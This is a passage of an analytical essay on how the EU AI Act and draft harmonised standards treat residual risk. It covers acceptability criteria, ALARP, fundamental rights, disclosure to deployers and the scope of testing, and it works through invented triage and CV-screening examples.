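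The premise about stopping risk reduction is also partly right. Technical feasibility rules out measures that nobody can build yet, but not expensive ones. Providers must address only the risks they can reasonably reduce, but this limit doesn't determine how far they must reduce them.

The premise about the state of the art still holds almost entirely, but the reference has moved to Article 8, where it applies to all the requirements for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228 defines the state of the art partly as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology". According to its introduction, the provider takes the state of the art into account when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. Concealment also remains a danger, because a provider that fears a literal reading has a reason to leave costs out of its risk management file.

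Proportionality, the principle that a rule's burden should not exceed what its aim requires, offers a basis for considering cost under the Act. Article 9 calls for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" among requirements. If these terms are read in light of proportionality, a provider could stop adding measures when the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, provided that it can explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. The triage provider could then sell version B. However, legislators wrote "technically feasible" when they could have written "reasonably practicable", which weakens this reading. Courts have not yet settled the question because the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027.

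Fraser and Bello y Villarino would have preferred ALARP in the text. It resembles the common law test for negligence, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. ALARP favours safety more heavily, because a precaution can be omitted only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Some practitioners require a greater disproportion as the risk grows. The cost might have to exceed the benefit by a factor of ten for a broken wrist, but by a factor of a hundred for a disaster that kills many people. They think this suits AI because some of its risks are unlikely but extremely severe.

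They also acknowledge the main objection to their view, which is that courts struggle to weigh such values even after an accident, and a company would have to weigh them before release, with a commercial interest in finding precautions too expensive. They answer that the law should resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution, and that regulators and affected groups should help decide what is acceptable. A company can understate the importance of its costs under any rule, but under ALARP an inspector would at least have a calculation to check.

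### Weighing benefit against risk

If a risk remains too high and further reduction is not practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to do a separate benefit–risk analysis, which examines whether the benefits of the device outweigh the risk. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power would reduce the risk of injury, but below a certain level the unit would no longer work.

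The contents list of prEN 18228 has no heading for benefit–risk analysis, but the draft may still cover benefits in its clauses on acceptability criteria or overall residual risk. The pages openly published so far don't show whether it does.

Benefit–risk analysis is easier to defend for a medical device, because the patient who runs the risk usually also gets the benefit. Version B of the triage tool spares eight patients from harm by shortening waits, but it harms four more than before by missing urgent cases, and the patients harmed are not the ones spared. In CV screening, benefit and risk are even more clearly separated, because the employer saves money while the applicant may miss out on a job. A benefit–risk rule for AI would have to specify whose benefits count.

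*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that the Act already weighs harm against purpose. For example, the Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. The potential intrusion on the worker is the same in both cases, so the purpose must explain the difference. The paper then adds a second balance, between how much regulation reduces risk and what it costs providers, deployers and regulators.

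Their examples mostly concern how legislators sort systems into prohibited, high-risk and unregulated groups. Legislators can decide that a public purpose justifies a risk to a worker's rights, but that doesn't mean a company may make the same decision about its own product under Article 9(5), particularly when the benefit is its customer's profit.

Even in medicine, methods for estimating benefits are still developing. BSI's *ISO/NP TS 24971-1 Medical devices* describes a planned revision of the guidance on ISO 14971 and cites a December 2023 workshop that presented examples of benefit estimation.

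### When the harm is to a fundamental right

So far the triage example has counted only injuries. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 patients speak little of the local language, and that 12 of version B's 24 missed-case harms fall on them. Their risk is 1 in 833, while everyone else's is 1 in 7,500. Version B still passes the benefit–risk and ALARP tests, because both use totals. Patients who face nine times the risk of others because of their language have good reason to call it discrimination.

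The usual way to combine different harms is to calculate expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E, and s(E) is the severity of its harm to people. The formula needs a common unit of severity, usually money. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes assign them a monetary value. In *Bindl v Commission*, EU judges awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But compensation for one past breach does not mean that a provider may plan future breaches at that price.

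Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with a right, without quantifying them. They also find a "severity-first" approach in the Act, where the assessor considers severity before probability. Expected risk can make an extreme harm look minor if it is improbable enough. The Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which has exceptions, doesn't depend on how often the technology causes harm.

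A severity-first rule for residual risk might require the triage provider to deal with the ninefold difference between language groups before it considers any total. A provider that began with probability could dismiss a harm rate of 1 in 833 as low and never ask who suffers the harm. Severity-first assessment still needs a threshold, which the ranking alone doesn't supply.

Leaving the method to providers allows "risk hacking", the paper's term for choosing the interpretation that gives the most convenient answer. For example, a provider might test its tool on 300 patients and observe no serious harm. If it estimates the probability of harm directly from the test, it will calculate both the probability and the risk as zero. Yet the same result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 1%, or serious harm to nearly 1,000 patients a year in these hospitals. A provider that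 used the direct estimate would have an incentive to test less. The paper recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would expose the gap between zero and nearly 1,000 patients harmed a year.

Assessors have little experience in judging what residual risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a Joint Research Centre analysis which found that no other EU product standards of this kind have to cover fundamental rights. This poses new problems for the bodies that check compliance.

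### Why the draft standard sets no level

The scope of prEN 18228 leaves acceptable risk levels to each provider's own "objective criteria". The wording comes almost word for word from ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Both documents cover products so varied that a single limit would make little sense. For example, a limit of 24 serious harms per 100,000 uses might be tolerable for emergency triage but far too high for an exam-marking tool.

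The word "objective" is harder to explain. CEN-CENELEC defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can show that version B causes 24 serious harms a year, but not that 24 is acceptable. Most plausibly, an objective criterion is one clear enough that two people applying it to the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Limits of 25 and 250 harms a year both meet that test. Such a criterion prevents a provider from changing its mind after seeing the results, but the provider can still set a lenient limit.

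Two annexes cover the basis for acceptability criteria. Annex C has about five pages on fundamental rights, with headings on how their protection varies and on setting acceptability criteria for "fundamental rights interferences". Annex D is one page on objective evidence in relation to setting the criteria. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give explanation and advice but add no requirements. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, a draft of the companion standard on quality management, refers readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for the "scope and strength" of fundamental rights. Some rights are absolute while others allow justified limits, so guidance on their strength could matter a great deal to a provider deciding which risks it may weigh at all.

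An earlier version of the scope, which still appears in Slovenian in CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the draft, includes methods for determining whether a set of measures would bring risks to an acceptable level. The draft went to the Commission in December 2025, and ETUC reported in February 2026 that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The new scope makes providers responsible for establishing criteria. It no longer mentions the methods, though the clauses may still contain them. The text may change again, since the German comment period closed only on 11 November 2026 and the catalogue forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.

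The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves developers to set their own criteria for accepting risk. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary and covers systemic risks from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Signatories justify their criteria, which normally define tiers of model capability, and they allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

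A capability tier serves a different purpose from a limit on harm. The triage provider can count missed cases, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot count attacks that have not happened, so it uses the model's capabilities as a warning sign. Reaching a tier shows that the developer needs stronger safeguards, but not what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

### Is acceptability a political question?

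Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object to leaving judgements about acceptable risk to developers. They argue that wherever the Act gives discretion over what is acceptable, someone has to make a normative judgement about what ought to be allowed. Expertise in building a system does not qualify a company to decide this for the people exposed to it. The Act nevertheless relies mainly on developers and other experts, whose view of a risk may differ sharply from the public's. Laux and colleagues call this approach largely paternalistic.

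They also reject the idea that a single judgement before release can establish trustworthiness, and argue that trust requires continuing controls, communication and accountability. They were writing about the 2021 proposal and public-sector AI, where citizens often cannot refuse to use a service. Emergency patients are in much the same position. The final Act requires risk management throughout a system's life, which partly answers their objection about timing, but Article 9(5) still gives patients no part in judging whether residual risk is acceptable.

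In another context, the Commission has itself called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote this from its statement on the precautionary principle. EDRi's *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence* concludes that standards must not settle questions that need a democratic decision.

This objection can be raised against both a standard that fixes the acceptable level and one that lets the provider choose it. If the private bodies that write standards lack the authority to decide how many missed emergencies are acceptable, that is a reason to leave the number out. But each provider then decides, with no more authority and a stronger interest in the answer. The objection therefore supports guidance from a public body, or a required role for affected people, more than it supports either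 version of the standard.

### Evidence that could support a criterion

The error rate of the practice being replaced is the most obvious starting point, but measuring it can require a very large trial. Version B and the nurses differ by only four harms from missed cases per 100,000 patients. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 2.2 million patients in each group. Counting missed urgent cases instead would require far fewer patients. If one in 20 missed cases leads to serious harm, the nurses miss 400 per 100,000 patients and version B misses 480, so the trial would need about 108,000 patients in each group. This works only if the nurses' misses and the tool's misses are equally dangerous, which researchers would have to check on a sample of both.

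A measured baseline can also be a poor guide. If nurses already miss more urgent cases among patients who speak little of the local language, requiring the tool to be "no worse than nurses" would let it continue the discrimination. Researchers should therefore report the old error rate for each group. Some AI systems replace nothing, so they have no old rate to measure.

Evidence about what people accept would have to come from those who could be harmed. Researchers could ask prospective patients whether they would accept four additional harms from missed urgent cases in exchange for eight fewer from waiting, then repeat the question with other numbers to find where opinion changes. Patients who speak little of the local language need to be consulted separately, because the other 90%, who barely face this risk, could otherwise outvote them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose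 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) calls for meaningful involvement of affected communities throughout a system's life. Asking them what is acceptable is most useful before testing, when neither the provider nor the patients know which limit the tool will pass.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest that each time a court prefers one right or interest to another, it reveals part of a ranking, and that more of the ranking could be reconstructed from many cases. Researchers might find that judges consistently refuse to trade a particular right against commercial benefit. A standard could then prohibit that trade for every provider, even if it did not set an acceptable rate for other harms.

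## Telling deployers and affected people about residual risk

A provider's judgement that residual risk is acceptable often depends on what other people do after the sale. The CV-screening tool, for example, stays within the provider's limit on wrongful rejections only if the employer trains its recruiters and has a second recruiter review low scores for applicants with employment gaps. An employer that doesn't know this may skip the training to save money and push wrongful rejections over the limit.

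### Who can use the information

The employer, the recruiter who oversees the tool and the applicant make different decisions, so they need different information.

| Recipient | Decisions the information could change | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (the deployer) | Whether to buy the tool, which jobs to use it for, how many reviewers to pay | How often each harm occurs, with and without the measures the employer must carry out |
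| Recruiter | Whether to accept a particular score | Which kinds of application the tool gets wrong, and how often |
| Applicant | Whether to explain a gap, ask for a review or complain | That the employer uses the tool, what it can get wrong and whom to contact |

For every 10,000 applications, the tool causes 20 wrongful rejections with both measures in place, 30 without the training and 50 without either. The provider's limit is 25. Suppose that 1,250 of the 10,000 applicants have gaps in their CVs and that 500 of those are qualified. All 20 wrongful rejections are among these 500 people, so their risk is 1 in 25, while the average across all applicants is 1 in 500. An employer can use the average to compare two tools, but it doesn't help a recruiter assess a particular CV, and it understates the risk to a qualified applicant with a gap by a factor of 20.

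### The sentence that disappeared

In its original proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission (2021) required residual risks to be acceptable and added that they "shall be communicated to the user". The final Article 9(5), in the Commission's consolidated text, has no such sentence. It mentions information only in point (c), under which the provider must supply whatever Article 13 requires.

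The proposal used "user" for what the final Act calls the deployer. Deleting the sentence therefore removed the employer's explicit right to be told about residual risk. It took nothing from rejected applicants, who were never users in this sense.

Article 13 only partly duplicates the sentence. Legislators may have thought the sentence redundant because Article 13 already deals with information for deployers.

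### What Article 13 requires

The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions for use must contain. Several items concern risk:

- the level of accuracy that the deployer can expect, including the metrics, and anything foreseeable that may affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
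- "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people
- the human oversight measures

The article doesn't use the term "residual risk". It requires information about the circumstances that may lead to a risk, but not expressly about the probability or severity of the harm once the controls are in place. It also doesn't require information about the overall residual risk or the criterion the provider used to accept it.

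For example, the retrained screening tool gives too low a score to 100 qualified applicants in every 10,000. If it makes no other errors, its accuracy is 99%. The provider could state that figure, explain that employment gaps can lead to unfairly low scores, and tell the employer to have a second recruiter review them. These instructions arguably satisfy the items on accuracy, circumstances and oversight, but the employer could not tell from them that 20 qualified applicants will still lose the chance of a job, or that the number will rise to 50 if it omits the review and the training.

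Article 13 could be read more strictly, because it also requires the instructions to be "complete" and "relevant", and the system to be transparent enough for deployers to meet their own obligations. An authority could argue that instructions without the rate of harm are incomplete. This reading fits the article's purpose well, but a provider that wants to disclose less can answer that legislators removed an explicit duty from the draft.

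### What reaches the people affected

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups face, and state what they will do if the harms occur. A city council that screened job applicants with the tool would have to do this, but most private employers would not.

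Deployers must take the provider's Article 13 information into account in this assessment, so anything the provider leaves out is likely to be missing there too. A council that knows only the 99% figure cannot estimate how many applicants with gaps it will wrongly reject. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), this year's amendments preserved the assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them. The final text still lets deployers cross-refer to a data protection impact assessment, which EDRi warns could become a shortcut that limits the exercise to data protection. Wrongful rejection because of an illness is mainly a problem of equal treatment, and a data protection assessment could easily miss it.

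Article 27 does not require the deployer to give the assessment to the people it covers. But if a system in the listed high-risk areas makes or helps make decisions about people, Article 26 requires the deployer to tell them. Under Article 86, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

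Such an explanation covers one decision already made. An applicant might learn that the tool gave a low score and that a recruiter accepted it, but would not learn that the tool leads to the rejection of 1 in 25 qualified people with gaps, the fact most likely to prompt a challenge. Applicants also have to suspect a problem before they ask. The draft standards define harm to include interference with fundamental rights "irrespective of the rightsholder's awareness", so a provider has to count harms that the victims never notice.

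It is reasonable not to give applicants detailed rates, because the figures come from the provider's test and may not fit a particular employer, and because an applicant can rarely refuse the tool without giving up the job. But neither reason is an objection to telling applicants that the tool can undervalue people with gaps and that they can explain a gap or ask for a review.

### Warnings and disclosures

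Medical-device standards separate information that reduces a risk from information about the risk that remains. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group behind the 2019 edition, explains the distinction. "Information for safety" tells users what to do or avoid to prevent a particular harm, as a warning against reusing a single-use device does, and it counts as a risk control measure. Disclosure of residual risk describes the risk that remains. A manufacturer might disclose that radiation therapy can redden the skin, or that patients may have blood in their urine after treatment for kidney stones. The doctor cannot prevent these effects by following an instruction, but can choose a different device for a patient who would tolerate them badly.

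Manufacturers apparently found the two hard to distinguish. The 2013 ISO guidance listed the distinction as one of the few subjects it was written to address, and its replacement, ISO (2020), has an annex on both.

A warning for the screening tool might tell recruiters to read the whole CV before they reject an applicant with a gap. A disclosure would state that recruiters who follow this warning still wrongly reject about 20 applicants in 10,000. That number is correct only if recruiters follow the warning, so a provider that overestimates how often recruiters follow its warnings will also understate the residual risk.

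Under the definitions Van Vroonhoven quotes from the usability standard for medical devices, intentionally disregarding safety information is "abnormal use", which is beyond what the manufacturer can reasonably control through the user interface, while a slip is a "use error", which the manufacturer must expect as part of normal use. A recruiter who has 200 CVs to read in an afternoon and forgets the instruction on the hundredth has made a use error, so the provider's estimate should include recruiters who forget.

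ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to inform users only of "significant" residual risks, so manufacturers have some discretion over what they disclose. One manufacturer could consider a risk of 1 in 500 significant and disclose it, while another could omit it.

### The 2012 rule against counting warnings

For several years, European manufacturers were not supposed to count information given to users as risk reduction. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 kept the international text but added annexes listing where that text departed from EU law. In one case, the standard treated information for safety, such as warnings, as a risk control, whereas the medical-device directive of the time required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks. According to the annexes, information given to users therefore could not reduce residual risk any further, and manufacturers "shall not attribute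 any additional risk reduction" to it.

The inference is weak, because a duty to disclose the risk that remains after a warning doesn't imply that the warning had no effect. A "high voltage" label can prevent some shocks, and the manufacturer can still tell users about the shocks the label doesn't prevent.

The rule made more sense as a safeguard. Printing a warning costs almost nothing, so a manufacturer whose device narrowly fails its criterion has an obvious incentive to add one and lower its risk estimate. The assessment body LRQA takes the rule to mean that a manufacturer should not reduce a risk score if the only additional control is a label or a warning in the instructions. If training counts as information, the screening tool would fail under this rule, because its estimated rate would remain at 30 wrongful rejections in 10,000, above the limit of 25, however well the training worked.

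The iTeh standards catalogue lists the 2012 European edition as withdrawn, and EU regulations have replaced the directives its annexes relied on. Van Vroonhoven reported no such discrepancies between the regulations and the 2019 edition. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* traces much of the earlier conflict to a 2007 annex that the 2019 revision removed. The medical-device regulation lists information for safety among the controls and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks. Manufacturers can again count a warning as a risk control, but they must verify that it works, as with any other control.

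Makers of medical devices therefore have an explicit duty to disclose residual risk, while the AI Act lost its version of that duty before adoption. The 2012 argument against counting warnings as risk reduction rested on a legal duty to inform users of residual risks, which Article 9(5) no longer contains. That article lists information and training among the things a provider must ensure when choosing its measures, so a provider has good grounds for counting their effect. The sensible condition is the one for medical devices, which requires evidence that the people who receive the warning act on it.

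### What the draft standards are known to cover

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, defines "accompanying documentation" as material containing information for users or for those accountable for the system's use, maintenance and disposal, including information relevant to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC notes that it can include instructions for use, an installation manual or a quick reference guide, and that it need not be in writing. It is separate from the technical documentation under Article 11, which the provider prepares mainly for authorities. A residual risk that appears only in the technical documentation may therefore never reach the employer.

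VDE's account of the draft standard, written before the draft went out for comment, includes a step in which the provider documents acceptable residual risks and communicates them in the instructions for use. If the final standard contains that step, it will restore in practice much of what legislators removed. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so the step would have less force than the removed sentence would have had.

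The rules on transparency, logging and human oversight were originally planned for a single document, prEN 18229-1, and the draft standard on risk management still refers to it as covering all three. The committee has since divided the subject, and the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging. Unless someone updates the reference, providers who follow it won't find the transparency rules there.

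Logs still matter for disclosure because they can show whether a stated rate holds in use. CEN's draft requires systems to record events automatically and in a way that helps deployers monitor how the systems operate. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For the screening tool, the logs could show how often recruiters overrule low scores for applicants with gaps. The employer would also have to re-examine a sample of rejected CVs to estimate how many rejected applicants were qualified, because the logs could not show this.

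Transparency now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-2. The abstract of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions requirements and guidance but not residual risk. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the draft only generally, as help with implementing transparency throughout a system's life.

prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight, and the German comment period on it closed in October. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a heading on "limitations on residual risk" under oversight measures that deployers carry out. The screening tool relies on such measures, but the heading alone doesn't show what the limitations are.

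### What providers disclose in practice

Medical AI offers the best evidence because its makers have had disclosure duties for longer. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) used 55 questions to assess the public documentation of 14 radiology products certified for sale in the EU. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% for transparency, with a median of 29.1%. Information on training data and on limits to deployment was often missing, and few makers gave caveats for particular demographic groups.

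*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a much larger American study, found a similar pattern in the public summaries of 691 devices that the US regulator had cleared up to 2023. About 95% of the summaries contained no demographic information, and only 28% reported a safety assessment.

Both studies examined only public documents. A hospital that buys a device also receives instructions for use, which may contain more information, so neither result measures how much deployers know. The results are better evidence of what patients can find out, because patients usually have only the public documents. A direct test of Article 13 would collect the instructions that employers, schools and banks receive and check each for the harm, its severity, its rate after controls and the conditions on which that rate depends.

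### Do readers understand the numbers?

Words such as "rare" communicate risk poorly. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, described side effects to 120 heart patients using either a verbal label or a percentage. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, labelled "rare" at 0.04%, the average estimates were 18% and 2%. Patients given percentages still overestimated the risk, but by much less. Vague wording may therefore deter people from using a safe product, as well as hide the faults of a dangerous one.

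Percentages also cause problems when readers have to reverse them, for example to get from a test's detection rate to the chance that a positive result is correct. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes a test of 160 gynaecologists. The doctors were told that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that the test detects 90% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. They then chose from several options the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 1 in 10, and 21% chose it. After a session that taught them to restate the percentages as numbers of women, 87% did. The same doctors answered before and after, so some of the gain probably came from the teaching itself rather than the new format.

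Recruiters face the same reversal. The screening tool gives too low a score to 100 of the 500 qualified applicants with gaps, or 1 in 5. But a recruiter who sees a low score doesn't know whether the applicant is qualified, and needs to know how often a low score is wrong. If the tool also gives low scores to 700 of the 750 unqualified applicants with gaps, then 100 of the 800 low scores belong to qualified people, or 1 in 8. If the instruction manual gives only the 1 in 5 figure, the recruiter has to do the same kind of calculation as the gynaecologists.

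People can understand a number without acting on it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports randomised experiments in which lay people made predictions with a model's help. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected how often they switched to its prediction, and the effect of the stated figure could change with what they observed. Recruiters get much weaker feedback, because they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The provider's statement may be the only evidence of error they receive, which makes its wording more important.

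### Two notices for the screening tool

At the rates used earlier, the screening tool exceeded its overall limit. Suppose the provider has since stopped it from showing health conditions to recruiters, which brings it within that limit. A vague notice to employers might read:

> The tool is 99% accurate. In rare cases it may undervalue some applicants. We have judged all residual risks acceptable. Users should apply their own judgement.

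A usable notice might read:

> The tool can give qualified applicants too low a score because of a gap in employment. In our test of 10,000 applications, 20 qualified applicants lost the chance of a job for this reason. The true rate may be anywhere from 12 to 31 in 10,000, and our limit is 25. All 20 had gaps, and about 1 in 25 qualified applicants with gaps will be wrongly rejected. These figures assume that a second recruiter reviews low scores for applicants with gaps and that every recruiter has completed our training. We expect about 30 wrongful rejections in 10,000 without the training, and about 50 without either measure. In about 1 application in 20,000, the tool reveals the application to the applicant's current employer, who dismisses the applicant. Counting both harms, we expect about 21 in 10,000, against an overall limit of 25. We have not tested the tool on schemes for people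 returning to work, where most applicants have gaps, so it should not be used for them.

The 99% describes the model's scores, while the 20 in 10,000 describes what happens to applicants after recruiters act on those scores. The range shows how uncertain the test result is. Because its upper end is above the provider's limit, a cautious employer might ask for a larger test before buying. The phrase "some applicants" does not make clear that the harm falls on people with employment gaps, many of whom have been ill or have cared for children. An employer that knows this can also see that the tool may expose it to discrimination claims.

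"Acceptable" gives the provider's verdict but not the limit used to reach it, so an employer with stricter standards has no basis for disagreeing. Nobody can check the warning about "appropriate human judgement". The usable notice names two measures and states the effect of omitting each, so the employer can compare the cost of training with ten more wrongful rejections in every 10,000 applications. It gives no figure for the model before retraining because the employer cannot undo the retraining. Van Vroonhoven likewise discourages manufacturers from estimating the risk a device would theoretically pose without a control that is always part of its design.

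Recruiters and applicants need shorter notices. The screen could show recruiters this message beside a low score for an applicant with an employment gap: "1 in 8 of these applicants is qualified. Read the full CV before you decide." The application form could state that the employer uses a scoring tool that sometimes undervalues people with employment gaps, provide a box for explaining a gap, and give a contact for requesting a review.

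A provider has little commercial reason to write a usable notice if its rivals don't, because its figures will look worse than a rival's "99% accuracy", even if the rival's tool harms more people. A required format would remove that disadvantage, but it would also impose costs on every provider, so standards writers should first have evidence that the format changes what deployers do.

### A trial that could justify a required format

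Researchers could test this by randomly assigning employers different notices about the same tools. One group would get the vague notice, another instructions that cover only the items in Article 13, and a third the usable notice. Each employer would decide which tool to buy, which vacancies to use it for, and whether to pay for the second review and the training. The researchers would know each tool's true error rates, so they could calculate how many wrongful rejections each set of decisions would cause.

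Suppose that half the employers given the Article 13 instructions keep both measures, 30% drop the training and 20% drop both. Their choices would cause an average of 29 wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications. If the usable notice changed those shares to 65%, 25% and 10%, the average would fall to 25.5. A study would need about 170 employers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 65% in the share that keep both measures, at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would therefore require about 510 employers, which is large but feasible.

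The scoring should also penalise excessive caution, because a notice that led employers to reject every tool would prevent all the tools' errors but might leave applicants worse off. The study should therefore include some tools that are safe enough to use without a second review and some that are better than the recruiters they assist. Researchers could test the recruiters' screen message in the same study, using CVs whose merits a panel had already judged, and count how many qualified applicants each version saved from rejection and how many minutes it added.

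If the usable notice works better than the Article 13 instructions, a further round of testing could remove one element at a time. The gain might come almost entirely from the rates with and without each measure. A standard could then require those few lines and leave the rest to the provider. If employers understood the notice perfectly but made the same decisions as before, there would be little reason to require a format, and standards writers would do better to make the tool less dependent on what employers choose to do.

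## What testing has to cover

In the usable notice, the provider of the CV-screening tool advised employers not to use it for return-to-work schemes because it had not tested the tool on them. This advice matters because a measured rate of harm applies only to what the provider tested. Suppose a return-to-work scheme attracts 10,000 applicants, 8,000 of them have gaps in their CVs, and 40% of those 8,000 are qualified, as in the provider's test. If each of these 3,200 people still has a 1 in 25 risk of being wrongly rejected, the tool would wrongly reject 128 of them, which exceeds the limit of 25.

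A provider sets the scope of a test by choosing what to test, the people and inputs, the conditions of use, the foreseeable misuse to include, the version, and the time.

### Two purposes that need different tests

Under Article 9(6) of the European Commission's consolidated text, testing is meant to find the right risk control measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

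A provider testing to choose risk-management measures wants to find failures. Its engineers might search for kinds of CV that the model gets wrong, retrain it and search again, or run the same CVs with and without a second reviewer. They can change both the system and the test as they learn. To show compliance, the provider has to keep both fixed and test the finished version on applications that the engineers have never used, against limits it set beforehand.

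If the provider uses the first kind of test for the second purpose, a version can pass by luck. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the tool, each on a different sample of 10,000 applications, and every version has a true rate of 30 wrongful rejections in 10,000. By chance, about one version in five will produce 25 or fewer and so appear to meet the limit. The probability that at least one of the 20 will do so is about 99%. If the provider then tests that version again on new applications, it has only about a 21% chance of passing.

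Article 9(8) requires tests before release, and during development as appropriate, but does not require repeating them after release. Article 9 then relies on data from post-market monitoring, which may not reveal a harm that nobody reports.

### What the standards settle

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 is a general series of software testing standards that defines test concepts, processes, documents and techniques. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the technical specification TS 42119-2, applies that series to AI. It requires developers to follow the series' processes and documentation rules, and to choose tests according to the risks they have identified. It refers them to ISO/IEC 23894 for identifying those risks, but that standard only offers advice and doesn't fix any part of a test's scope.

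This approach depends heavily on the first step, identifying risks. A provider that never thinks of return-to-work schemes has no identified risk to test for. The specification counts risks to the development project as well as risks from the product, so a provider could spend much of its testing on problems that would hurt only itself.

The draft European standard prEN 18228 takes its definitions of testing and of a test plan from the same series. CEN-CENELEC defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them, and a note specifies that the plan is a written part of the risk management file. Clause 8 may narrow some of the choices below, but its requirements are not in the free pages.

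| Choice | What the law and standards provide | What the provider has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | TS 42119-2 lists test levels for code, data, the model, combined components, the whole system and acceptance | Which levels to use, since the 29119 series doesn't always require all of them |
| People and inputs | TS 42119-2 includes tests of data quality and representativeness | Which groups and kinds of input to represent |
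| Conditions of use | TS 42119-2 describes model tests as checking performance in the intended context of use | How closely the test must resemble that context |
| Foreseeable misuse | prEN 18228 defines it to include deliberate and accidental misuse by all relevant types of user | Which misuses to test and which to assess in other ways |
| Version | TS 42119-2 applies data and model tests to each model in a system | Which later changes call for a new test |
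| Time | Article 9(8) requires tests before release, and TS 42119-2 calls periodic repetition of model tests essential | How often to repeat them, and when to stop |

Most of these choices can determine whether the screening tool passes. The figures below continue the invented example, in which the model gives too low a score to 100 qualified applicants in every 10,000.

| Scope of the test | Wrongful rejections in 10,000 | Result against a limit of 25 |
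|---|---|---|
| Trained recruiters, second review, ordinary vacancies | 20 | Pass |
| The same, but recruiters are rushed and accept 35% of the wrong scores | 35 | Fail |
| The same as the first test, on a return-to-work scheme | 128 | Fail |
| Employer rejects every low score automatically | 100 | Fail |

The last row is a case of foreseeable misuse. Article 9(6) requires consistent performance only for the intended purpose, but testing must also ensure compliance with Article 9(2), which requires the provider to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The Act doesn't require a test of each misuse, so the estimate could still come from expert opinion. Here a test would take little work, since the provider already knows how many qualified applicants get low scores.

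### Testing the model without its users

Testing a model alone can give a very different result from testing it with the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this difference in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants read medical scenarios and had to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever source they would normally consult.

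| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left important symptoms out of their messages, and others overlooked a correct suggestion among several wrong ones. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, but these simulations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. A provider that replaced human participants with simulated ones to save money could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

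The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in the spring of 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The models' age matters less for the comparison between the two kinds of test, because the same models did well alone and poorly with users.

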